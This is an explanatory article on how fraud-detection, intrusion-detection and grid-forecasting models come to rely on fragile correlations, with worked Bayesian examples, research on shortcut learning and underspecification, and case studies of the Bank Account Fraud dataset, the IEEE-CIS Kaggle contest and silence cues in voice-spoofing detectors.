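# Fragile correlations in fraud detection and critical-infrastructure AI under changing conditions

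## What do fraud and infrastructure models predict, and what is a fragile correlation?

Fragile correlations are statistical links between an input and an outcome that hold in a machine learning model's training data but weaken or reverse when conditions change. They matter most where organisations rely on models for routine judgements. Banks and payment companies use such models to pick out the few fraudulent payments among millions of genuine ones. Network defenders use them to spot intrusions, and power grid and factory operators use them to forecast demand and detect equipment faults. The training data also contains details that correlated with the outcome only for a time, such as the browser version that one gang of card thieves favoured, or the daily pattern of electricity use before households fitted solar panels. A model can get good results from those details for years, but it starts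 making mistakes on cases it used to get right when the thieves update their software or households install panels.

### One payment, from checkout to confirmation

Suppose somebody orders a €420 phone from an online shop and enters a card number. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the checks on such a payment, based on its industrial partner's working system. First, the card issuer's server checks the card's status, balance and spending limit. Hand-written blocking rules then screen the payment. The real rules are confidential, so the paper gives a made-up example that blocks any internet payment to an unsecured website. Both steps take milliseconds. The phone order passes, and the issuer authorises it.

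After authorisation, the statistical part of the system takes the amount, merchant, card and time and adds some history: what the cardholder usually spends, how many payments the card has made today, and where the last purchases took place. Each of these inputs is a *feature*, and x is the full list of features for one payment. Some hand-written rules use x to score the payment (one made within an hour of a payment on another continent might score 0.95). A *classifier*, a model that sorts cases into classes, also uses x, here to estimate the probability of fraud. Because the payment has already been authorised, a high score in this design mostly helps prevent the next fraudulent purchase by letting the bank block the card, as the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* explains.

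Someone has to choose the *threshold*, the lowest score that leads to action. For Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, it depends on staffing. Investigators can phone only so many cardholders a day, so the k riskiest payments become alerts and the rest go unexamined. The payment company Stripe uses fixed thresholds and scores payments before sending them to the card network. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, its model uses hundreds of inputs to give a score from 0 to 99. By default, Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more. It allows those that score 65 to 74 but marks them as elevated risk, and some shops have a person review these.

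The *label*, written y, is the answer recorded later, either fraud or genuine. If the phone order raised an alert, an investigator calls the cardholder and records the answer. Otherwise, the cardholder may notice the payment on a statement and dispute it. According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, a payment that nobody disputes within some period, such as a month, counts as genuine by default, so unnoticed fraud is labelled genuine. Some banks also send investigators a few randomly chosen payments regardless of score, as *FAA Framework* (2025) describes, which gives them labels for payments that the model rated safe. The model is then retrained on the labelled payments.

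A fraud model therefore predicts the label, which is close to fraud but not quite the same thing, so the same payment can get a different prediction if the label changes. Stripe's older risk score estimates the probability that a payment leads to a fraud dispute or an early fraud warning. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* announces that the company is retiring the blocking rule built on that score in favour of several separate models. One of the newer scores is also meant to detect fraud that never ends in a dispute, such as a payment with a stolen card whose issuer settles the matter internally.

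### Hits, misses and false alarms

Engineers fit a classifier on one set of labelled cases, the *training data*, and check it on a separate set, the *test data*. The results depend heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are truly positive, which is tiny for card fraud. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts fraud at 0.014% to 0.016% of card payments by number in 2024, and at 0.033% by value. Cyprus Mail's *Fraudsters target high-value credit transfers in Cyprus as losses double* (2026), citing the Central Bank of Cyprus, gives a euro-area rate of 0.016% by number for the first half of 2025, or roughly one payment in 6,000. At that rate, a model that labelled every payment genuine would be right more than 99.98% of the time but would detect no fraud.

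Two other measures are more useful. *Recall* is the share of all true cases that the model flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true. Suppose a million payments include 160 frauds, and a detector catches 128 of them but also flags one in a thousand genuine payments. Its recall is 80%. It produces about 1,000 *false positives*, or wrongly flagged payments, so its precision is 128 out of 1,128, or 11%. If the bank phones the customer about every flagged payment, nearly nine out of ten calls will be about genuine payments.

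In symbols, with base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f (the share of genuine cases that the model flags):

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

If the base rate halves and nothing else changes, precision in this example falls to about 6%. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues judge a detector by the precision of its alerts, because investigators might start ignoring alerts when too many turn out false.

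### What the infrastructure models do

An *intrusion detection system* checks network traffic or process data for signs of attack. It is the infrastructure model most similar to a fraud detector. Its features might be the length of a connection and the size of its packets, and its label is attack or harmless. In a power station or waterworks, it may also cover the operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control the physical process.

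The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, is a good example of how infrastructure operators use predictive models. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reviews the tools ERCOT uses now and those it might use later, starting with forecasting. A load forecast predicts how much power customers will draw from inputs such as temperature and time of day, and a renewable forecast does the same for wind and solar output. ERCOT already forecasts how full the grid's batteries will be and how much power large flexible customers will use over the next two hours, the next day and the next week. These tools update every hour and average the results of several models.

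Anomaly detection often works without labels. A model learns what sensor readings normally look like and flags departures from that. One common type, the autoencoder, compresses a set of readings and then reconstructs them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the readings are unusual, but not necessarily that there is a fault. Stability assessment, which ERCOT lists as a possible use of AI, involves predicting whether voltages would hold, or what would happen if a line or generator went offline. ERCOT's existing security calculations are slow enough to limit how many cases it can study in real time, and a faster model might let it study more.

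### Fragile correlations and incidental features

Suppose the gang described earlier runs its script on one browser version, which appears in half of all frauds and 1% of genuine payments. At a base rate of 0.016%, a payment from that browser has a 0.8% chance of being fraud, fifty times the average, and any sensible learning method will pick that up. A year later, ordinary customers have moved to the same version and it appears in 20% of genuine payments, so the chance drops to 0.04%. Then the gang changes its script, and only 5% of frauds come from that version. The chance is now 0.004%, a quarter of the average. The browser version has become weak evidence that a payment is genuine, but a model that nobody retrained still treats it as a sign of fraud.

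The link between browser version and fraud was a *fragile correlation* because it held in the training data, then weakened, then reversed. The browser version is an *incidental feature*, an input that accompanied fraud because of how the data arose. Stealing with a card number doesn't require a particular browser version. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that is built on such features and scores well on test data resembling the training data.

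Researchers define spurious correlations in two ways. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) calls a correlation spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, even if the correlation is perfect. In one example from sheet metal manufacturing, models that predicted product quality from sensor data gave priority to production speed over the forces applied to the metal. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the input into core features, which look the same within each class in training and in testing, and spurious features, which do not. A fragile correlation is spurious in this second sense. The first sense is closer to the idea of an incidental feature, and applying it requires a judgement about the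 task that cannot be derived from statistics.

Steinmann and colleagues also separate correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. The gang really did use that browser, so that correlation is of the first kind. But if a security team records its attacks in a laboratory and its harmless traffic in an office, anything peculiar to the laboratory's machines will predict attacks, but only in that dataset.

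How reliable a feature is depends on what keeps its link to the outcome in place and whether that could change. Even the link from a causal feature, meaning one whose change brings about a change in the outcome, can drift. Outdoor temperature affects electricity demand because people switch on air conditioning in the heat, but the same heat produces more demand once more homes have air conditioners. Many reliable predictors do not cause the outcome at all. Vibration, for example, is a symptom of wear in a bearing. The mechanics of the machine link the two, so the reading stays useful the next year and often in similar machines elsewhere.

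Fragile correlations differ from both random noise and sensitive proxies. If card numbers ending in 7 had more fraud last March by chance, the pattern will most likely vanish in a second sample from the same month, so an ordinary test will expose it. A fragile correlation would appear in both samples because it is real while it lasts. A sensitive proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for income or ethnicity, raises a question of fairness even if its link to the outcome is stable. Some features are both sensitive and fragile, and fixing one problem does not fix the other.

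### Three kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Any of three quantities can change: P(x), how often each combination of features occurs; P(y), how often each outcome occurs; and P(y given x), the probability of an outcome once the features are known.

When P(x) changes, the mix of cases changes. The ECB's *Payments statistics* (2026) reports 32.9 billion contactless payments at euro-area shop terminals in the second half of 2025, 11.9% more than a year earlier, while card payments as a whole grew 7.9%. If a contactless payment of a given kind is as risky as before, only the mix has changed. A record heatwave can change the mix for a power grid model in the same way. Temperature may affect demand as it always did, but the model was trained on few such days and may extrapolate badly. Statisticians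 call this kind of change *covariate shift*, and the survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) lists it among the field's standing problems.

A change in P(y) is a change in the base rate. Criminals might simply attempt more of the same fraud. Cyprus Mail reports that the card fraud rate in Cyprus rose from 0.011% to 0.013% in a year, though the figure alone cannot show whether the frauds looked the same. The grid counterpart is an ageing fleet of transformers that fails more often, with each failure looking on the sensors as failures always have. Bayes' rule gives the effect:

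odds of y given x = [P(x given y) / P(x given not y)] × base-rate odds

If the bracketed term does not change, every case's odds rise by the same factor. The model still ranks cases in the right order, but its probabilities are too low and its threshold may need moving.

Fragile correlations do harm through *concept drift*, a change in P(y given x) itself, where the same inputs come to imply a different probability of the outcome. (A pure base-rate change technically counts too, as a mild case.) For example, if a customer made a bank transfer from her own phone after passing strong authentication, the multi-step identity check that EU law requires for many payments, that used to be good evidence that the payment was genuine. The EBA (2025) warns of a rise in fraud that tricks legitimate users into authenticating the transfer themselves, and where that happens the same inputs indicate more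 risk. On the grid, rooftop solar panels mean that a sunny noon at 20 degrees implies less demand than it did before. In both examples, the relationship between inputs and outcome changes by different amounts for different cases, so the model's ranking of cases goes wrong as well as its probabilities.

### Why these fields are exposed

One reason is that fraud is rare, and serious grid failures are even rarer. A bank with a million card payments a month sees perhaps 160 frauds. If a single gang commits 60 of them, its habits appear in more than a third of the fraud examples the model can learn from.

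Confirmation of fraud also comes late, often weeks after the payment. In energy, the delay varies. A load forecast can be checked as soon as meter readings arrive, but ERCOT admits that its rule-based checks could miss some pricing errors in its market for more than six months.

Unlike the weather, fraudsters and intruders also respond to the models, looking for whatever a detector misses. The EBA notes that newer fraud often targets payments exempt from strong authentication.

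Equipment changes even when no one is trying to defeat the model. By the end of 2025, 93% of euro-area payment terminals accepted contactless cards, according to the ECB, so a model trained on data from an earlier mix of terminals would now receive different inputs. Power grids are adding batteries, solar farms and large new customers. In a review, ERCOT warns that tuning a model for the grid takes continuous effort because the grid sometimes changes very fast.

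## Why does a model learn a fragile correlation, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

Most classifiers learn by *empirical risk minimisation*: software adjusts the model until its average error on past cases is as small as possible. With n past payments, where f(xᵢ) is the model's estimate for payment i and yᵢ is the recorded label, the software minimises

average error = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

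The loss is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. Any feature that lowers the average loss is useful, whether it predicts fraud because of how the fraud works or because of a habit one gang had one spring. Nothing in the data separates the two cases. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It receives pictures and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird, so the water in the background is as good a clue as the bird.

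### A worked example with two features

In this invented example, a bank has records of 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and 99,000 are legitimate. Feature S is a data-centre network address, which shows that the payment came through a hosting company's computers and not a home or mobile connection. It appears in 80% of the frauds, because the fraudsters run their scripts on rented servers, and in 1% of the legitimate payments. Feature C is a payee account already reported for fraud. It appears in 60% of the frauds and 1% of the legitimate payments.

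By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds that a payment with a given feature is fraud are the prior odds, here 1/99, times the likelihood ratio, which is the share of frauds with the feature divided by the share of legitimate payments with it. For S the ratio is 80, so the posterior odds are 80/99 and the probability is 80/179, or 44.7%. For C the ratio is 60 and the probability is 60/159, or 37.7%. If the bank flags every payment that has the feature, this probability is the flag's precision, so S has higher precision than C as well as higher recall.

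Then a phone maker launches a privacy relay, a service that hides customers' home IP addresses by sending their traffic through data centres. S now appears on 10% of legitimate payments. Later the fraudsters switch to home IP addresses, and S appears on only 20% of frauds, while C stays the same throughout.

| Feature and period | Frauds marked | Legitimate payments marked | Likelihood ratio | Precision | Recall |
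|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S in the training data | 800 | 990 | 80 | 44.7% | 80% |
| S after the relay | 800 | 9,900 | 8 | 7.5% | 80% |
| S after the fraudsters move | 200 | 9,900 | 2 | 2.0% | 20% |
| C throughout | 600 | 990 | 60 | 37.7% | 60% |

S loses its lead in precision long before the relay reaches 10% of customers. If q is the share of legitimate payments that carry S, the two features tie when 0.80/q = 60, which gives q = 1.33%. That is 1,320 legitimate payments instead of 990, so 330 customers switching on the relay would be enough. (S would still catch more fraud than C at that point, and the bank might reasonably keep it.)

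A real model would use both features. Suppose that S and C are independent among frauds, and also among legitimate payments. Log loss, a common loss for probability estimates, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On the original data, the lowest average log loss is 0.056 with neither feature, 0.037 with C alone, 0.027 with S alone and 0.018 with both. Training will therefore use S even when C is available, and an engineer who deleted S would see the test score get worse.

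The resulting model gives a payment with S but not C a 24.6% chance of being fraud, and a payment with C but not S a 10.9% chance. After both changes the true figures are 0.8% and 35.0%, so the order has reversed. If investigators can check 1,790 of the 100,000 payments and start with the highest scores, they find 800 frauds before the changes but only about 133 afterwards, because payments with S alone fill most of the queue. A bank that instead checked every payment with C would find 600 frauds among 1,590 payments in either period.

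C stays constant here only because the example stipulates it. Real criminals can open new payee accounts too.

### Why a random split misses the problem

Engineers usually choose the test data by shuffling past cases and holding some back. If the bank holds back a fifth of its payments, the test set will contain about 200 frauds, of which 160 carry S, and 19,800 legitimate payments, of which 198 carry S. The precision of S on the test set is 160/358, or 44.7% again. The measured recall varies by a few percentage points by chance, but the test cannot show the effect of the relay, because every payment in both the training and test sets dates from before it.

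*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the same problem in image classification. Validation data (the cases engineers use to choose between models) and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. A model that relies on these correlations can therefore score well during selection and evaluation, then perform much worse once it is in use.

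More data from the same months does not help, because it only gives a more exact estimate of the same 44.7%. *Cross-validation*, in which engineers repeat the split so that each part of the data serves once as the test set, has the same limitation. A random split also puts related cases in both the training and test data. If one gang committed 60 frauds in a month, about 48 would land in the training data and 12 in the test data, and recognising the gang from the training data would raise the model's test score.

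The cases that could expose a shortcut are also rare. Only about 40 of the 200 frauds in the bank's test set lack S, so a model that misses all of them can still have 80% recall. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept a strong spurious correlation in their validation data and found that the data had too few exceptions to choose and tune models reliably, even with methods designed to remove shortcuts.

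An out-of-time test, which uses payments from a later period than the training data, would catch the effect of the relay if the relay had launched by then. If the relay launched a month after the last test payment, S would also score well on this test.

### Underspecification

In the example, S scores better than C before the change. Sometimes the models score equally well, and the test gives no reason to choose between them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training setting. People tend to treat such models as interchangeable, but they can behave very differently in a new setting.

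If S had marked 60% of frauds instead of 80%, S and C would have had the same precision and recall. One neural network might then rely more on S and another more on C, depending on their random starting weights. The bank could not determine from a test on past payments which of the two networks would survive the relay.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment that isolates this effect. The researchers trained fifty image classifiers with the same design on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training cases. The fifty models were practically equivalent on the standard test. On blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted pictures, accuracy on some of these tests varied between models by orders of magnitude more than on the standard test. The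 pattern persisted in larger models that had first trained on 300 million images. In a related experiment on eye scans, the seed made more difference on images from a new type of camera than the ordinary test suggested, which matters to any operator who replaces sensors.

The same project studied models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, which are closer to fraud models because their inputs are not images. The records contain physiological signals, such as lab results, and operational ones, such as when staff ordered a test. D'Amour and colleagues found that fifteen models scored alike on the ordinary test but diverged when the timing and the lab orders changed. Removing the timestamp did not reduce performance on the ordinary test. A model that relied less on the hospital's timetable was therefore available, but the ordinary test score gave no reason to look for it.

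Underspecification differs from a structural failure, in which the fragile model has the best score on the available data. With S at 80%, the bank has a structural failure, because even if it trained a thousand models with different seeds, every good one would use S. With S at 60%, the problem is underspecification, and an extra test that imitates a privacy relay could pick out a sturdier model without lowering the ordinary score.

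### Three ways a fragile correlation gets into the data

*Data leakage* occurs when a training input contains information that would not exist yet at the moment of the decision. Suppose a bank's database overwrites a card's status with "blocked" once an investigator confirms a fraud. In a model trained on the current database, blocked status will predict fraud almost perfectly, but at the time of a new payment the status is still "active". An energy forecaster makes the same mistake by training a day-ahead model on measured temperatures, since the model will only have a weather forecast when it is used. D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar medical case, in which models for detecting skin cancer relied on surgical ink marks, which doctors draw around moles they already find suspicious.

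A leaky model usually fails as soon as it goes live. An out-of-time test may not reveal the leak, because the bank's database also overwrites the card status in the later months used for the test. To find the leak, someone has to rebuild each input as it stood when the decision was due.

*Sampling artefacts* arise from how people collected or labelled the cases. In an example that Delzer and Bender cite, a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on markings specific to each hospital, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. In fraud detection, a bank's own investigations can create a similar artefact. Suppose that S marks 600 of 1,000 real frauds, and investigators check every payment with S and find all 600. Customers notice only 150 of the other 400, so the remaining 250 are recorded as genuine. Of the 750 recorded frauds, 80% carry S, compared with 60%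 of all real frauds. The investigation rule has made S look like a better clue than it is, and a model trained on these labels will keep sending investigators to payments with S.

Steinmann and colleagues trace all correlations of this kind to selection bias, meaning that the dataset is not a representative sample of the world. They note that someone can also create one deliberately. In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants cases in the training data so that the model learns a link that suits the attacker. Testing on cases from another source, such as a different bank or hospital, is more likely to reveal a sampling artefact than testing on a larger sample from the same source.

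The third cause is a real but temporary regularity, like the link between S and fraud in the worked example. The fraudsters did use data centres, the bank recorded this correctly, and the address was available when the payment came in, so the data contain no error to correct. If the bank had removed S on the first day and flagged C alone, it would have missed 200 of the 800 frauds it was catching. Leakage should be removed from the data, but with a temporary regularity the developer has to decide how much present performance to give up for protection against a change that might not happen for years.

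### When theory predicts a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which studies predictors that work from lists of features and not images, gives a formal definition of a spurious feature. Like Barsbey and colleagues, it splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, but it defines them by the information they carry. During training, the spurious part carries information about the outcome that the core part lacks. During use, it carries none. In symbols:

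in training: P(y given core, spurious) ≠ P(y given core)

in use: P(y given core, spurious) = P(y given core)

This definition is clear but strict. In the worked example, S still has a likelihood ratio of 2 after both changes, so it carries a little information and would not count as spurious. The bank's model fails anyway, because it weights S as if the ratio were still 80.

The simplest reason for a model to use a fragile feature is that the stable features only partly predict the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that the most accurate classifier on the training data must then use the spurious feature too. This applies to most fraud detection, where no single input is enough to identify fraud.

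Their own results cover a more surprising case, in which the stable features predict the label perfectly and the model still uses the shortcut. They prove this can happen in two ways for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. Both depend on the data having a majority group, where the shortcut gives the right answer, and a minority group, where it gives the wrong one.

The first mechanism is geometric. Given enough time, standard training on separable data tends towards the classifier with the smallest weights that put every training case on the correct side by a fixed margin. In the image data Nagarajan and colleagues examined, fitting more cases took larger weights, perhaps because a larger dataset contains more odd examples. The classifier can then keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for most cases and the stable features for the few exceptions. Let r be the size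 of the weights needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed to fit every case. If the shortcut feature is +1 or −1 and the required margin is 1, the weight on the shortcut is at least 1 − 2√r. When r is 0.01, that weight is at least 0.8. Flipping the feature then moves the score by at least 1.6, which puts any case that only just met the margin on the wrong side.

The second mechanism is that training is slow to correct an early reliance on the shortcut. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share p of cases, the first training steps increase its weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is zero when p is one half and close to its maximum when p is near one. Later steps can undo this, but the shortcut's influence relative to the stable features shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Going from a thousand units of training time to a million would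 only halve it. To check the effect in neural networks, the researchers built a balanced image dataset and then copied the majority cases until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. The copies contained no new information, but the networks relied on the shortcut more. In the simple tasks covered by the proof, linear models trained on data with neither kind of imbalance did not rely on the shortcut.

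Neural networks may also learn the easier feature first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of neural network training, that early in training the network learns a spurious feature faster than the core feature if the spurious feature is frequent in the data and stronger than the core feature.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a small two-layer network through training. The true rule in their data is "exclusive or", where the answer depends on whether two inputs differ, and neither input helps alone. A payment analogy is a shop serving two countries, where an order is fraudulent exactly when the card's country and the delivery country differ. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the answer nearly all the time. The network learns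 to use the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it confidently classifies the majority of examples, where the shortcut matches the answer, little error is left to learn from, and the true rule stays suppressed. Accuracy falls towards zero on cases where the shortcut is misleading, even though the network has seen enough data that it could have learned the true rule had the shortcut been absent.

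That theorem assumes an extreme correlation, in which the share of misleading cases shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the shortcut. The proofs cover only linear classifiers and simplified or small networks, so they are suggestive at best for a fraud detector built from decision trees.

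### Models that rely on shortcuts less

A standard classifier learns P(y given x), the probability of the label given the inputs, and can stop learning once a few features predict the label well. A *generative classifier* learns P(x given y), which means modelling what whole frauds and whole genuine payments look like, and then applies Bayes' rule. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared the two approaches on five image and text benchmarks. On the waterbird pictures, standard training got 32.2% of cases right in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, while the generative classifier got 79.4%. The generative classifier had the best result under changed conditions on all five benchmarks. On the toxic-comment benchmark, it raised accuracy in the worst group from 53.3% to 61.4%, but accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

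The advantage depends on the core feature being reliable. Li and colleagues also compared a simple generative method with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, in a simulation. When the core feature had little noise, the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after only 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands to rely on it less. When they made the core feature four times as noisy, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

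This is a serious limitation for fraud detection, where the stable features tend to be noisy. The calculation with S and C is a small generative classifier, because it estimates how often each feature occurs in each class and multiplies the likelihood ratios. It still ranked payments with S alone above those with C alone. Li and colleagues also say that their image models require too much computation for most practical uses, and they did not test fraud data or other tables of business records.

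Training settings can matter as much as the type of model. Barsbey and colleagues varied the *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment during training, and found that larger rates made networks rely less on spurious features across a range of mostly image datasets. They link this to confident mistakes early in training. A network that takes large steps gets some of the exceptions badly wrong, and these mistakes seem to push it towards the core features. But they too focused on tasks where the core features determine the label perfectly. With S and C, the model with the lowest average error before the relay is one that uses S, whatever the learning rate.

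## Which incidental features do fraud detectors rely on?

No single input identifies most fraud, so models also use whatever technical details arrive with a payment or application, such as the type of device, the network address or the length of the visit. Banks rarely publish which of these details their models use. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) gives a partial view of one bank by introducing the Bank Account Fraud dataset, which is derived from real online applications to open an account. Some applicants were fraudsters who used stolen or invented identities and planned to max out the credit line or receive illicit payments through the account.

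The researchers chose the columns by training 200 versions of a decision-tree model on the real applications. They took the five best versions and pooled the thirty features that each used most often, which gave 43 features, then cut these by hand to thirty. Each of the thirty was therefore used often by at least one strong model on real data, although how often a model uses a feature does not show how much accuracy the model would lose without it.

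### The signals and what would break them

A *device fingerprint* combines details such as browser version, operating system and screen size into a rough identifier for a phone or computer. Fraudsters often use many identities on a few machines. In the bank dataset, `device_distinct_emails_8w` counts the email addresses used from one device in eight weeks, and `device_fraud_count` counts earlier fraudulent applications from it. Software that gives every application a fresh fingerprint defeats both counts, while browser privacy settings that make devices look alike can group honest customers with fraudsters. The operating system, recorded in `device_os`, is more clearly incidental, because its link to fraud can disappear as soon as fraudsters switch tools.

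An IP address shows roughly where a connection comes from. The dataset's `foreign_request` column marks requests from outside the bank's country. Some fraudsters work from abroad, but honest customers travel, and a fraudster can rent a connection in the bank's country. The correlation between connection type and fraud is fragile too, as in the earlier worked example with a data-centre address.

Free email accounts are easy to open in bulk, and a script that invents addresses may not match them to the applicants' names. The bank dataset has a feature for each of these signals, `email_is_free` and `name_email_similarity`. Commercial services offer more features, and Mastercard's data dictionary for developers lists the number of days since an address first appeared and the date its domain was created. A fraudster can let addresses age or take over an old inbox, while an honest customer who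 uses a new alias for every shop will look suspicious. Kount's *How to Configure Email Insights in the Agent Web Console* also lists how often merchants' rules have declined payments linked to an address. A crude rule that wrongly declines an honest customer raises that count, which makes her next payment look riskier and can lead to another decline.

Session length (`session_length_in_minutes`) can separate a script or a practised fraudster from someone filling in the form for the first time. But if the bank cuts its application from five pages to two, everybody finishes faster, and a model trained on the old form may treat ordinary customers as scripts. Autofill and AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf have a similar effect.

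The bank dataset has no columns for typing or pointer movement, but some fraud systems record keystroke rhythm, pasting and mouse movement. People usually type their own name and birth date fluently, whereas someone using a list of stolen identities may paste these details or hesitate. Password managers, dictation and touchscreens change how honest customers enter the same details. Fraudsters can also program scripts to pause and make typing errors.

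Form metadata covers how an application arrived and which fields the applicant filled in. The column `source` records whether the application came through the website or the mobile app, and `phone_home_valid` records whether the home phone number is valid. An invented applicant may have no working landline, but as households give up landlines, many real applicants won't have one either. The link between `source` and fraud may last only while scripts are easier to run on the website than in the app.

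### What the Bank Account Fraud dataset can show

The published rows describe artificial applicants. Jesus and colleagues added random noise to the original records, grouped ages and incomes into bands, and trained 70 *generative adversarial networks* on the result. Each of these systems trains one network to produce artificial records and another to tell them from real ones. The researchers used the best system to generate six datasets of a million applications each.

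The data covers eight months, from February to September. Fraud makes up between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications, depending on the month, and is more common in the later months. This variation affects precision even if no feature changes. The researchers set the threshold so that the model wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants. A model with 55% recall would then have a precision of 8.6% in the month with the least fraud and 14.3% in the month with the most fraud. In the month with the most fraud, recall could fall to 31% before precision dropped below 8.6%, so a bank that tracked only precision could miss a serious decline.

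The base dataset changes from month to month in whatever way the generator reproduced. Variant V adds a deliberate fragile correlation. Its two extra columns help identify fraud in the first six months, at least among the larger of two applicant groups in the original design, but not in the last two months. The researchers trained 100 models on the first six months and tested them on the last two. Recall was much lower than in Variant III, where the extra columns remain useful, and the models that performed best on the base data were not necessarily the best once conditions changed. The experiment mimics fraudsters learning to avoid detection, but the researchers chose the size and timing of the change, so it cannot show how often real features fail this way.

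The generated records also differ from the real ones. A model trained and tested on the real applications had 75.4% recall, compared with about 55% for one trained and tested on the generated data. A model trained on real applications and tested on the published version of the generated ones had only 37.2% recall. The strongest correlation with fraud fell from 0.090 in the real data to 0.050 in the generated data, and two very weak correlations changed sign. Jesus and colleagues recommend the generated data for evaluating methods but warn against using models trained on it in a working fraud system.

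### How the Vesta contest rewarded finding the customer

In 2019, the payments company Vesta and the engineering association IEEE ran a fraud detection contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. The data covered 590,540 labelled online card payments, about 3.5% of them marked as fraud. It included email domains, network connections, browsers and operating systems, though Vesta masked the meaning of many columns.

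In the competition's data, a legitimate payment could be labelled as fraud. According to tkravichandran, a contestant who blogged about the competition, after a fraudulent payment the organisers also applied the fraud label to the associated client account, email address and billing address. This is a paraphrase of the rule, not the organisers' own wording. Under this rule, if a thief used a card once and the cardholder then bought groceries on the same account, the groceries could count as fraud too. Nothing about the groceries would suggest fraud, so the best way to predict the label would be to work out whose account it was.

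The data had no customer ID, so the winners pieced one together from card details, counts and time gaps. In their summary, which TEAM EDA reposted as *IEEE-CIS Fraud Detection 1st Solution*, they call client identification the main "magic" and claim to have found almost all of the 600,000 unique cards. To illustrate the use of time gaps, suppose a column gives the number of days since a card was first used. Subtracting that number from the payment date gives the same starting date for every payment on that card.

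NVIDIA's *Leveraging Machine Learning to Detect Fraud*, which draws on team member Chris Deotte's account, adds that he combined a card field, an address field and the purchaser's email domain, then calculated averages for each combination, such as the usual amount spent. The email domain was therefore useful partly because it helped tell customers apart, whether or not any domain was itself risky. In *What worked and by how much*, tkravichandran reports that similar averages moved his entry from the top 30% to the top 10%. He did not keep the reconstructed ID itself as an input.

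Recognising a customer isn't necessarily a shortcut, because a bank already knows whose card it is and a recent fraud on the card is a good reason for caution. But what the model learns from the labelling rule is fragile. At a company that labels each payment separately, the same model could flag many legitimate purchases made after a fraud. The contest score would not show this problem if the test and training payments followed the same labelling rule.

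According to NVIDIA, Deotte trained a separate model on each of 242 features using the first month of data, tested it on the last month, and removed 19 features that did no better than chance. This test catches features whose correlation with fraud disappears or reverses, but it would miss a feature whose correlation had become much weaker.

### Silence as a sign of a real voice

Fraudsters can also use synthetic speech to impersonate people, and researchers have built detectors to catch it. The best-known training data comes from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) found that real recordings in the 2019 data had much longer silences at the start and end than many of the fakes. Text-to-speech systems usually don't produce these silences, because developers trim them from the systems' training recordings.

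To test how well silence alone could identify fakes, the researchers trained a small network on only the length of the silence before the speech. They measured its *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts the same share of fakes as it rejects of real recordings. Guessing would give 50%, but the network's rate was 15.1% on the 2019 evaluation data, and 17.4% and 19.9% on two sets from the 2021 challenge.

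They then trimmed the silence and tested four larger detectors, all of them neural networks:

| Detector | What they trimmed | Error with silence | Error after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | Training audio | 3.6% | 15.5% |
| ResNet | Training and test audio | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | Training and test audio | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | Training and test audio | 8.3% | 27.3% |
| LSTM | Test audio only | 7.4% | 35.3% |

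With the silence trimmed, all four detectors did worse than the small network that was given only the length of the silence. But not all of the increase in error is due to the shortcut. As Müller and colleagues point out, recorded silence contains faint background noise that a speech generator may not imitate well, so trimming also removes some legitimate cues. The small network's result is cleaner evidence of the shortcut, because duration was its only input.

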